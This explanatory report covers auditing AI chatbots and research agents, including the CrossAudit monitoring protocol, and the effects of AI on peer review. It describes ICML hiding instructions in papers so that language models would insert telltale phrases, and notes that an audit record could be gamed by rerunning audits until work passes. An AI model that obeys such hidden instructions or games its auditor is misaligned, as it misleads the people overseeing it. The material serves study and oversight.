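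Microsoft's search engine stopped showing AI summaries for the failed queries after NPR passed them on, and Google said it updated some answers. An auditor who reused those questions would record an improvement even if the systems still failed every similar question. Publishing a correction does not reliably end the problem either. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the false claims.

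An audit can run more often only if writing its questions and marking the answers takes less work. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) automated both. Every day for two weeks in February 2026, its software collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC regional services, wrote multiple-choice questions about them, gave the questions to six chatbots and scored the replies. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an account of the study, reports results for 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The best system answered 95.6% correctly. Average accuracy was 79.3% for questions from the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. The chatbot had often failed to find the Hindi article and had answered from an English source with different facts.

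These scores are probably higher than ordinary users would see. Accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 percentage points when the researchers asked for free-form answers. When they added one false detail to each question, GPT-5 got 19% right and Grok 4 got 70%. New questions every day at least prevent an operator from fixing only the items on a known list. But the software ran for two weeks, and Stanford HAI described the findings in June, more than three months after the last test. Daily testing shortens the delay for users only if somebody acts on the results as they come in.

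### Continuous audit

In a continuous audit, software records and checks a system's work as it happens, and people review a sample of that work and anything the software cannot settle. The operator first needs logs that record, for each answer, the question, the sources the system retrieved, the model version and the prompt in use. If an auditor finds that one version misreads a database, she can look up every answer that used both and warn the people who received them. The logs also contain any private matters people asked about, so the operator has to limit who can read them.

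The operator can also run a set of test questions on each change to the model or prompt before releasing it, and hold the change back if the results get worse. A fault that the tests detect never reaches users, so the average wait of T/2 doesn't apply to it. These tests miss outside changes, such as a new propaganda site that the system starts to cite, because they run only before a release.

Alarms that detect drift, a gradual or sudden change in the system's performance, can cover some of that gap. The automatic checker in the earlier example catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. If it checks 10,000 claims a day and 1% are false, it flags about 268 on a normal day, give or take 16. The operator sets the alarm at 317, so at the normal error rate it goes off by chance about once a year or less. If the error rate doubles to 2%, the average rises to 336 and the alarm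 goes off on roughly 86% of days.

The alarm works much less well for small groups of claims. For a subject with 100 checks a day, a doubled error rate raises the average number of flags from 2.7 to 3.4, a difference nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. Watching a hundred large subjects separately would produce a false alarm every week or so. The alarm also responds only to change, so it does not go off for a subject that the system has always got wrong. And a big news event may trigger it by bringing harder questions, even if the system has not changed. People therefore have to inspect the flagged answers to find out what happened, and a random sample of the unflagged ones to find out what the checker misses.

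### CrossAudit

*CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) describes a continuous audit for scientific research by AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human help. The research agent submits its work in batches. Scripts first check for mechanical defects, such as missing units or incomplete records of where data came from. Then an AI auditor from a different company checks the batch against a human-written rulebook. The auditor receives only the submitted files, not the research agent's prompts or reasoning.

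The auditor can block a batch only by citing a rule, and it cannot overrule a script that has failed the batch. It records matters of judgement, such as a debatable choice of parameter, as advice that does not block the batch. The research agent may revise blocked work, but after three rounds without agreement, a person decides. The agent and the auditor use models from different companies because models tend to favour their own writing, though the two models' errors may still be correlated.

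All of this goes into git, the system programmers use to record every change to a set of files. The research sits in one store, which the auditor cannot write to, and the rulebook and audit reports sit in another, which the research agent cannot write to. Each verdict lists the exact versions of the files, rules, checks and prompt it was based on. If a file changes afterwards, the old verdict no longer applies and the work needs a new one.

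Dong ran a closely related version on his own computational chemistry research, with an agent built on Anthropic's Claude doing the work and an OpenAI model auditing it. By 3 August 2026, 21 audits had found 23 distinct problems, and later audits had confirmed that 20 of them were repaired. The median audit took six minutes. The first seven audits reported 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0 problems, falling partly because the early ones covered a backlog of old work. After that, the number settled at roughly one to three per audit. The auditor reported problems 39 times, including repeats, and 25 of those reports cited the same rule, a good indication that another script to check that rule would save work.

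The record has no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these problems Dong would have caught anyway. A confirmed repair shows only that the research agent satisfied the auditor; the original work may have been right, or the repaired work may still be wrong. The median problem took one further audit to close, counted from when the auditor first reported it. The data don't show how long defects had gone unnoticed before then, or how many the auditor never found, so they can't be used to estimate d.

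Dong and Chen tried to measure detection directly by planting 43 defects in 20 of 30 artificial batches. The scripts found 17 defects and a Claude-based auditor found 38. An auditor using GPT-5.1 found 41, or 37 under stricter scoring, but it blocked all 30 batches, so its verdicts did not separate the defective batches from the ten clean ones. One rule required a source for "each numeric entry", which GPT-5.1 applied literally and Claude applied according to its evident purpose. The answer key had also been public by mistake, so Dong and Chen withdrew their claim that the trial was blind and call the results exploratory.

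False alarms matter because a person has to settle each dispute. CrossAudit saves human time only if few batches reach a person, and Dong and Chen did not record how much time people spent on repairs. If an auditor blocks everything, the human work again grows as fast as the machine's output.

The record also keeps only the auditor's reports, not the full exchanges with the model, and readers must take the operator's word for which company's model did the auditing. An operator could rerun an audit until the work passed and publish only that result. Even if the operator is honest, the record cannot reveal a miscalibrated instrument or a wrong dataset that the agent described accurately.

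CrossAudit suits work that can wait. A chemistry project loses little by pausing six minutes before it publishes a claim, but few people would wait that long for a chatbot's answer. A chatbot's operator could more easily use the same procedure for new prompts and models, and rely on sampling and alarms to monitor the answers.

### Auditing the developer

*Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal, distinguished three layers of auditing: governance audits of the companies that build models, model audits between initial training and release, and application audits of products built on the models. The layers were meant to inform one another. For example, if a model audit found that a model invents legal citations, an auditor of a legal product built on it would know to test for that. The paper left open who should do the auditing and how to make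 companies act on the findings.

Recent audit laws, such as Illinois SB 315, fit the governance layer best, because they concern a developer's controls on risk rather than the truth of individual outputs. A company could therefore have sound controls in the law's sense while its chatbot gives voters the wrong election date. Procedures usually change more slowly than answers, so a periodic audit of procedures stays current for longer. The same approach could cover accuracy if the auditor also examined whether the developer keeps usable logs, tests each change and responds to alarms. The auditor could also plant known errors in a test copy of the system and measure how long the developer's checks take to find them.

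## What high volume has done to peer review

An auditor can choose how many claims to check, but the editors of journals and conferences have to deal with every submission. When more manuscripts arrive, they must recruit more people, spend less time on each paper, or turn more papers away before an expert reads them. Normally, an editor screens a manuscript and finds reviewers, the reviewers read it and write reports, the reviewers or editors discuss the reports, and an editor decides whether to accept the manuscript.

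Volume has grown quickly. Dahl, who manages the ScholarOne submission system at the company Silverchair, reports that its journals received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after 17% growth the year before. AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as for its previous edition, according to Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

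On ScholarOne, submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. Journals with fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 received 81% more in early 2026, while those with over 1,500 received 20% more. Part of this difference may be statistical, because a journal that happened to have a slow quarter in 2025 would count as small and then seem to grow when its submissions returned to normal. But small journals often depend on part-time and volunteer editors, so any real increase is hardest for them to handle.

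### Screening

The most detailed record comes from the management journal *Organization Science*. *More Versus Better*, by the journal's AI task force (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), covers 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. Submissions rose 42% from the 23 months starting in January 2022 to the 23 months starting in January 2024. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and was available for about half of the first period, so this is not a clean before-and-after comparison.

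To estimate AI use, they ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that scores text from 0% (human) to 100% (machine-written). They also scored 230 full manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had high scores throughout, but some with low-scoring abstracts also contained a lot of AI writing, so the lowest group in the table includes some AI use. By February 2026, most submissions showed some AI use. The table covers submissions after ChatGPT's release.

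| AI score of abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Editors rejected 62% of the papers scoring above 30% without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43% of the rest. The high-scoring papers made up a quarter of submissions but only 18% of what reviewers received. Screening therefore kept much of the extra volume from reviewers, but it took editors considerable time. The journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60, all volunteers, and some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year.

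Editors elsewhere are also rejecting more papers without review. On ScholarOne, these rejections grew 72% between 2022 and 2025, while total decisions grew 43%. Editors made 1.69 such rejections per acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025, which implies that acceptances grew by about 17%.

The deputy editor who screens a paper at *Organization Science* is a generalist within a subfield, so she may have to judge work outside her specialty. This makes it tempting to judge a paper by how well it is written, which AI has made misleading. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace in *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that articles now sound better but their arguments are often incomplete.

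*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) examined whether preprints, papers posted online before peer review, were later published in a peer-reviewed venue. It scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Publication is an imperfect measure of quality, particularly here, because some of the preprints had only a few months to find a journal before the data ended in June 2024.

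Gartenberg and colleagues used a similar measure but counted complexity as bad writing. By that measure, the average abstract in January 2026 was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than in January 2021. AI-written abstracts had more jargon and more abstract nouns, but hedged less and gave more specifics. An editor who still takes dense, formal prose as a sign of serious work would now tend to favour the wrong papers.

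### Finding reviewers

AAAI responded to the doubling of its submissions by tripling its programme committee, the people who review papers and oversee the reviewing, to 28,000. Submissions per member therefore fell by about a third. The organisers removed papers that broke the submission rules, and each of the remaining 22,977 received at least two human reviews and one from an AI system that the conference ran.

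In the coverage formula, H grew faster than N. But when a committee triples in a year, most of its members were not on it the year before, and nobody has reported how well those members reviewed. Verma notes that early-career researchers already do much of the reviewing, almost always unpaid.

Journals usually rely on volunteers, and fewer people are agreeing to review. A reader commenting on Dahl's post cited an industry report in which researchers' availability to review fell by almost a third between 2018 and 2024. Some conferences avoid this problem by requiring authors to review. The supply of reviewers then grows with submissions, but it includes people who would rather not review.

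### Reading

Reviewers who are short of time can have a language model write the report. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026), on DSHR's Blog, recounts how Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, scanned some 19,000 papers and more than 70,000 reviews from ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Pangram judged 15,899 reviews, or 21%, to be fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. The papers were more often human work, with 61% rated mostly human-written and 9% rated as having more than half AI content. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, so a flagged review did not necessarily break its rules.

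ICML, another large machine-learning conference, banned AI use for reviewers under what it called Policy A, and then tested compliance. The organisers sent out files containing instructions that people could not see but a language model would read. According to Semafor, the instructions told the model to include telltale phrases in its review. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* reports that this caught 506 reviewers, 51 of whom had used AI in more than half of their reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 offending reviewers who were also authors.

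This trap gives much stronger evidence against an individual reviewer than a guess based on writing style, because a person is unlikely to write the planted phrases by chance. But it misses reviewers who delete the phrases, rewrite the output or describe the paper to the model in their own words, so the true number of violations was probably higher than 506.

At *Organization Science*, more than 30% of recent reviews show some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript and adjusted for each reviewer's usual habits. Reviews with high AI scores were about as long as the others but much harder to read, and they used more words about theory and fewer about data. Word counts are a crude measure of attention, but if they are roughly right, AI-written reviews focus less on the data, where a factual error would do most harm.

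### Discussion and decision

Machine-written reviews make editors' jobs harder because they have to work out which criticisms come from a careful reading. At *Organization Science*, papers whose reviews had high AI scores were no more likely to be rejected than others. Gartenberg and colleagues suspect that editors ignored these reviews and relied on their own judgement or on the other reports, though they did not observe this. If they are right, a paper with three reports, one of them written by AI, has in effect had two reviewers, even though the journal's records would show three.

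The journal's filter has worked so far, because nearly all the articles it published had abstracts scoring below 15%. But authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, where another editor has to screen it. Of 412 rejected papers scoring above 70%, only about eight (1.9%) had already appeared in another journal, compared with 0.8% of rejected papers scoring below 15%. None of the eight or so appeared in a selective journal, but many of the other high-scoring papers may still be under review.

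### Fabricated references in accepted papers

Language models often invent references to papers that do not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that between 14% and 95% of the citations were invented, depending on the model. Authors, reviewers and editors can catch these by looking each one up, so the invented references that remain after publication are a useful measure of how much checking took place.

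In the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers and searched for their titles in two large databases, then in Google Scholar. Because some real references are too obscure or badly formatted to match, they treated the share that failed to match before ChatGPT as ordinary error and counted only the excess as fabricated. By August 2025, this excess was 0.27% of references in a sample of published biomedical articles and 1.91% in preprints from the social sciences, law and humanities. They estimate that the four collections studied gained nearly 147,000 fabricated references in 2025. Most affected papers contained only a few fabricated references, which a spot check of the reference list would usually miss.

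Zhao and colleagues also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained unmatched references. After peer review and editing, 85.3% of the suspect references remained. This figure may overstate the failure, because some of the unmatched references were probably real works missing from the databases, and a reviewer would have had no reason to remove those.

A separate audit in *The Lancet* found much lower rates. Retraction Watch reports in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that one biomedical paper in 2,828 cited a nonexistent work in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The audit checked only references with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and left out the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references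 used in number of medical papers*. It probably missed many invented papers, since they are less likely to have an identifier, so the steep rise is more informative than the rates themselves.

Audits of conference papers find higher rates, perhaps because conference authors use AI more. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) points out that three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found fabricated citations in about 300 of 17,842 papers from language-technology conferences, or 1.7%.

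These audits need human checking because software flags many references that aren't fabricated. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found that most suspicious references in the computing education literature had incorrect details or were valid variants. Manual checks confirmed at least one fabricated reference in 2.3% of papers at one 2026 conference.

A fabricated reference shows that a paper's authors cited something they had not read, and that nobody caught it although a search would have taken a minute or two. The paper's main result can still be true. Zhao and colleagues think that papers more often cite a real source that does not support the claim, and that this is much harder to detect.

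Reviewers also missed serious problems before AI. Semafor reports that one publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023. Retraction takes time, so its editors had probably accepted most of them before chatbots were widely used. That count doesn't measure how often reviewers miss problems, but the *FactReview* trial offers a rough baseline for people working without AI. If the additional problems reviewers found when they had the tool's report were real, unaided reviewers missed at least 40% of what they could have found.

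### What AI-text detectors can show

The estimates of AI use at *Organization Science* and ICLR depend on Pangram. Its makers claim 99.84% accuracy on human-written text. Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which it wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of human texts and missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts. Pangram classified 15,899 ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and about 60,000 as not. If people wrote all of the 60,000 and the error rate was 0.1%, about 60 of the flagged reviews were human work. Those errors would hardly change the 21% estimate, but they would matter a great deal to the reviewers wrongly flagged.

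As with automatic checks of claims, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when AI-written text is rare. If only one text in 1,000 were AI-written, about half of such a detector's flags would be false.

Error rates may also be higher on real papers than in tests, because real papers often mix human and machine writing. Detectors can become less accurate as models change and authors adapt. Contaldi (2026), a physicist who avoided detectors in his own study of preprints, cites research showing that earlier detectors were biased against non-native English writers. Gartenberg and colleagues guarded against such errors by reporting only totals and by scoring texts from the two years before ChatGPT, nearly all of which were classified as human-written.

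A detector also examines only the wording. A researcher could do months of careful laboratory work, have a model write it up and get a high score, while another could have a model invent the data and describe the results in her own words. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to write code, outline sections and improve phrasing for their own article, which scored 8.8% after extensive human editing.

A high AI score does not show that a paper is wrong. Across all submissions in Gartenberg and colleagues' data, papers with higher AI scores were more likely to be rejected, even after adjusting for readability. But when they compared papers by the same author, AI use no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision, while readability still did. The simplest explanation is that people who write weaker papers rely more on AI, so a high score reflects who submitted the paper more than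 what AI did to it. The same-author comparison may also have included too few papers to detect a modest effect. Editors reject papers based on their opinion of merit and fit, and nobody in this study checked whether the papers' claims were true.

### Whether AI caused the increase

Submissions to *Organization Science* were already rising before ChatGPT. Gartenberg and colleagues attribute nearly all of the later growth to AI, because the number of papers scoring above 15% rose while the number scoring below 15% fell. The same thing would happen if the journal's usual contributors had started writing with AI and the extra papers had come from another cause, such as a growing research community.

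Career incentives are one cause of the rise in submissions. In 2005, the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their publications in a list of journals that includes *Organization Science*. Gartenberg and colleagues compared 48 schools that had strongly increased their publishing in those journals after 2005 with 48 similar schools that had not. After ChatGPT's release, monthly submissions per school rose by about 0.1 more in the first group than in the second, or a little over one extra paper a year. Nearly all of that difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. Excluding schools in mainland China and Hong Kong made the difference smaller and less certain. The result suggests that AI and incentives work together, since AI makes it easier to write another paper and the ranking gives a reason to do so.

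Paper mills also add volume, as do researchers who split one project into many papers. ICML complained of "thinly sliced contributions" in its rules for 2026 and said generative AI made the problem worse.

Kusumegi and colleagues used 2.1 million preprints to estimate AI's effect on individual researchers' output. They compared researchers' monthly output before and after their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, relative to similar researchers who showed no signs of AI use. Output rose 36% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 53% on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% on SSRN (social science). They did not claim that AI caused the whole increase.

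Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this way of dating adoption can produce an apparent increase in output when there is none. If a meaningless flag lands on 20% of papers at random, the month before an author's first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, so it tends to be a month with few papers. In their simple model, output that month averages 20% below normal, so a return to normal looks like a 25% rise. They repeated the analysis with flags for the ordinary words "data", "paper" and "find", and got an average increase of about 45%, compared with 43% for their version of the AI detector.

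*A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written in reply, accepts that the problem is real but argues that it explains only part of the increase. Flagging papers by common words catches more papers than the detector does, which exaggerates the false increase. Compared with a random flag set to the detector's own rate, the detector still showed about 13% more output. Other methods that avoid the dating problem gave increases of 7% to 25%. The original figure of 36% for arXiv therefore looks too high, though some association remains. Even that may not be causal, because researchers may take up AI when they already have more to write.

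Some of the extra papers may be good work that the language barrier had held back. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21 million abstracts and found that writing style changed most among scholars in non-English-speaking settings, whom AI may help to publish in English. Kusumegi and colleagues found the largest increases in output among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, up to 89% on bioRxiv. But the error that Renault and colleagues identified grows with the share of papers flagged, so it would exaggerate the increase most in groups that use AI most. Editors at *Organization Science* rejected submissions from teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries at a much higher rate during screening, and AI use did not narrow the gap.

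Contaldi counted arXiv papers by field. Between January 2022 and November 2025, the number of papers outside computer science grew about 8% a year, close to arXiv's long-run rate. Nearly all the acceleration in those years came from computer science, where research on AI was expanding. AAAI's doubling is therefore weak evidence that AI writing tools raise volume, because an AI conference would have grown quickly without them.

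The pattern changed at the end of 2025, soon after companies released AI agents capable of long research tasks. Since then, submissions outside computer science have run 17% above trend. The excess is largest in mathematics and statistics, where a person can do all the work at a desk, and generally smaller in experimental and observational fields. Single-author papers in mathematics rose 70% in a year, while papers with several authors rose 33%. More researchers or stronger incentives would not easily explain a change this sudden, or why it varies across fields in this way. Two thirds of the growth in mathematics came from an increase in the number of authors, which is also evidence against a few paper mills being the main source.

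The argument still depends on timing, and Contaldi acknowledges that an unrelated change in the formal sciences could have produced the same pattern. His own paper is an example of what he describes. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, and he estimates that the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

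## Using AI systems as reviewers

Some reviewers already let a language model write their reports without saying so. Journals and conferences can also use AI openly to comment on a manuscript as a colleague might, to look for specific errors such as a total that does not add up, or to score the paper and recommend whether to accept it. A mistake matters least in a comment, which the author can ignore, and most in a decision, because nobody may look at the paper again.

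### Comments on papers and on reviews

At its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each paper a clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp et al., 2026) describes the system. A model examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, and could run code to test calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then wrote a review, checked it for unsupported statements and revised it. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, which OpenAI covered with donated credits. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers.

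Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review. They rated AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying technical errors (0.67 points on a five-point scale). They also found that AI reviews overemphasized minor issues, contained more technical errors of their own and gave slightly more unhelpful suggestions. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their view of the paper.

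These are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from AI. Only 2,009 of the questionnaires concerned AI reviews, so at least nine in ten of the 22,977 AI reviews got no rating. Authors liked the AI reviews more than committee members did, perhaps partly because a review without a score cannot get a paper rejected. An author's belief that a review is good at finding errors does not show that the errors were real.

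Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, show how much a review's form can influence ratings of its reasoning. They had a Claude model rate the reasoning in reviews from 1 to 5 without seeing the papers. The 101 reviews by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public AI tool, averaged 3.50, and human reviews from three 2025 conferences averaged 2.86. Differences in length and venue explained about three quarters of the gap. The AI reviews also came from a public showcase, which may have displayed the better ones. A judge that has not seen the paper cannot tell whether a criticism is correct, so these ratings mainly measure how analytical a review sounds.

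ICLR tried a more cautious approach in 2025, using AI to comment on the human reviews instead of the papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, report a randomised trial of nearly 45,000 reviews. Their software looked for vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks, and privately sent the reviewer suggestions for fixing them. It did not suggest new criticisms. The team randomly assigned the papers to three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would receive feedback.

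In a trial of AI feedback on peer reviews, 26.6% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This comparison slightly favours the software, because it gave no feedback on 2,692 reviews that it classed as good enough already. Counting every review selected for feedback, including those that received none, at least 22% were revised. Researchers who compared the versions blind found the revised reviews clearer and more informative, and reviewers selected for feedback had longer discussions with authors. Feedback cost about 50 cents a review. The trial supports AI as an editor of reviews, but it did not measure whether reviewers caught more errors, so it does not show that AI makes the checking more reliable.

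### How one system looks for errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) describe SKEPTHICAL, a reviewing system they built. It extracts claims from a paper, gathers evidence, runs checks and reports each result with a reason.

Two models from different companies read the paper and list numerical statements that someone could check, such as percentages that should add up to 100. For each one, they copy the number and at least eight consecutive words of the passage containing it. A program keeps only the statements that appear on both lists. Another model then reads each passage, without being told which number the others reported, and must pick the same number. This removes numbers that a model misread or invented. Ordinary code then does the arithmetic, for example by adding up a table row and comparing the result with the printed total. If they differ,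 a fixed rule determines how serious the problem is, and the discrepancy goes into the report.

To check equations, one model copies out the central ones and a model from another company checks the copies for errors. The second model also compares standard formulas with their usual form, because a derivation can be consistent and still start from the wrong equation. Algebra software then tests whether the two sides of each equation are equal, and another program checks the units. A model combines the results into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain.

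To check citations, a model selects up to ten important statements that rely on other papers. The system downloads those papers from arXiv, and another model reads each one and judges whether it supports the statement. A second pass adds up to three statements that look suspicious. Meanwhile, other models read the whole manuscript for general problems, such as a conclusion that contradicts the results.

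SKEPTHICAL takes about 24 minutes and costs $2.41 per paper. Reviewing all of AAAI's papers would therefore cost about $55,000, which a large conference could probably afford. But the system checks only part of each paper. It looks up at most 13 citation claims, and only when it can find the cited paper on arXiv. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude trace the system's detections and found that its citation and number checks missed errors mainly because it had never selected the claims that contained them. A clean report therefore means only that the system found no errors in the claims it selected, which are not a random sample.

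### A test with planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues compared SKEPTHICAL with eleven other systems on 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data. They kept one clean copy of each paper and made three altered copies, each with up to four planted errors: one in a citation, one in a number, one in an equation and one of a general kind. The errors ranged from subtle (a changed second decimal) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). Three AI judges from different companies decided which of the 357 errors each review had found.

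The table shows seven of the configurations. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs and had access to arXiv. The last column gives the share of a system's flags on the clean copies that the test classed as clearly wrong.

| System and prompt length | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | Citation errors found (astro / ML) | Wrong flags (astro / ML) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
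| SKEPTHICAL | 71% | 77% | 47% / 53% | 3% / 4% |
| GPT-5.5, 5,946 words | 61% | 81% | 18% / 58% | 3% / 13% |
| GPT-5.5, 471 words | 69% | 76% | 29% / 42% | 17% / 21% |
| GPT-5.5, 27 words | 61% | 64% | 22% / 29% | 9% / 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 27 words | 37% | 44% | 9% / 13% | 1% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 27 words | 12% | 11% | 4% / 0% | 7% / 4% |
| Claude Code, 5,946 words | 61% | 73% | 27% / 60% | 4% / 7% |

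The choice of model made the largest difference. Given the same short request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors in the astrophysics papers as Gemini did. Instructions also mattered. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote 21 programs to check calculations with a long prompt and none with the short one. It never opened a cited paper with either prompt, although it could have. An editor who hears that a reviewer "used AI" therefore knows very little about how carefully anyone checked the paper.

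SKEPTHICAL's clearest advantage was in checking astrophysics citations, because its procedure required it to open the sources. The advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the other models seemed to have learned enough of the literature to detect many wrong citations without looking them up.

Overall, SKEPTHICAL found about the same share of errors as GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt, but far fewer of its flags were wrong. The test may exaggerate that difference because it used SKEPTHICAL's own mathematics checker to decide which mathematical flags were wrong, and most of the extra false flags in astrophysics under that prompt were mathematical.

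The results come from small samples of short papers, and each overall rate has a margin of error of about five to nine percentage points. In a blind check of one paper, a human annotator agreed with the AI judges on 127 of 132 decisions, and in the other five the judges had been too generous. The test's designers also built SKEPTHICAL, though they froze it the day before the astrophysics papers appeared. Planted errors may not resemble the ones authors make, and the test did not cover novelty, missing controls or whether an experiment was adequate. No human reviewers took the test, so it can't show whether AI finds more errors than people do. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so the best current systems may do better.

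### Scores and decisions

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two models score 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers had given clear rejects an average of 3.4, borderline papers 5.4 and clear accepts 6.8. When the models read only the text, both gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Subtracting a few points would correct the inflation but would not help an editor tell strong papers from weak ones.

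One of the models also acted as editor, reading each manuscript and its reviews before deciding whether to accept it. Its decisions matched the conference's 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted every paper with an average AI score of at least 6. Since the averages were around 7, that rule must have accepted nearly every paper.

Alharbi also tested whether the authors' identities influenced the models. Some versions of a paper named highly ranked universities, some named invented small institutions and some named nobody. One model's average scores were 7.44, 7.38 and 7.43, and the other's were equally close. This result is encouraging because prestige does influence human reviewers. But the models gave almost every paper a 7, so their scores could reveal little favouritism, and an invented institution may not carry the same stigma as a real one with a poor reputation.

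The models also missed most errors. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers and confirmed that each could be found. The models caught 12% with an ordinary prompt and 22% with instructions to cross-check claims. With the ordinary prompt, they never detected a reversed trend, such as a claim that accuracy fell when the tables showed it rising. Supplying the figures lowered detection and raised scores, and half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had not received. One of the two reviewing models also judged which errors the reviews had caught, although a human recheck of 63 judgements agreed with 92%.

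These results are a poor guide to current systems because both models have openly available weights and date from late 2024 and early 2025. The difference between Alharbi's detection rates and those for SKEPTHICAL does not measure progress, because the two tests used different papers, errors and rules for counting an error as found. The method is still useful, particularly the comparison of scores for papers that people had clearly accepted or rejected. Anyone who wants AI to score submissions should repeat it with the model they plan to use.

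The conference trials avoided this problem by leaving decisions to people. In ICLR's trial, the organisers did not use the AI's suggestions to decide which papers to accept. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a randomised experiment at another large conference, where people still submitted the scores. Papers there received nearly the same scores and decisions whether or not their reviewers were allowed to use language models.

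### Checking what reviewers claim

Reviewers make claims too, and some are false. For example, a reviewer may complain that a paper lacks a comparison that is in its appendix. Editors rarely have time to check every such complaint, and AI reviews give them more to check.

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach on reviews that SKEPTHICAL uses on papers. The software splits a review into single claims and retrieves the manuscript passages closest in meaning to each. A model then labels each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or not determined, and shows the passages it used.

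The team tested it on 800 claims from reviews at two 2024 conferences. Based on the authors' replies, 217 claims were supported, 310 partially supported, 189 unsupported and 84 undetermined. Authors have an interest in disputing criticism, so the 24% of claims labelled unsupported is not a reliable measure of how often reviewers are mistaken. When the team labelled the claims from the manuscript alone, it could not settle 359 of them. Many criticisms concern something outside the paper, such as whether a method is new, or are matters of opinion.

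When given retrieved passages, the models correctly labelled between 74% and 90% of claims taken directly from papers. On reviewers' claims, they matched the labels based on authors' replies only 23% to 32% of the time, about as often as random guessing among four labels. The models had not seen those replies, which explains some of the disagreement, but their best result against labels based on the manuscript was still only 51%. Such software can save an editor time by finding the relevant passage, but it is not accurate enough to decide which criticisms to disregard.

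### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a checker finds 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. An editor runs it on 10,000 claims, of which 1% are false. The checker flags 80 of the 100 false claims and 495 of the 9,900 true ones. Only 80 of its 575 flags, or 14%, are right.

The flags still save a lot of work. At 15 minutes a claim, people could check all 575 flagged claims in 144 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the full 10,000, and they would find 80 of the 100 false claims. A random sample of 575 would contain about six false claims. But if the editor sent the flags straight to authors, about six in seven would be mistaken, and authors would soon stop reading them.

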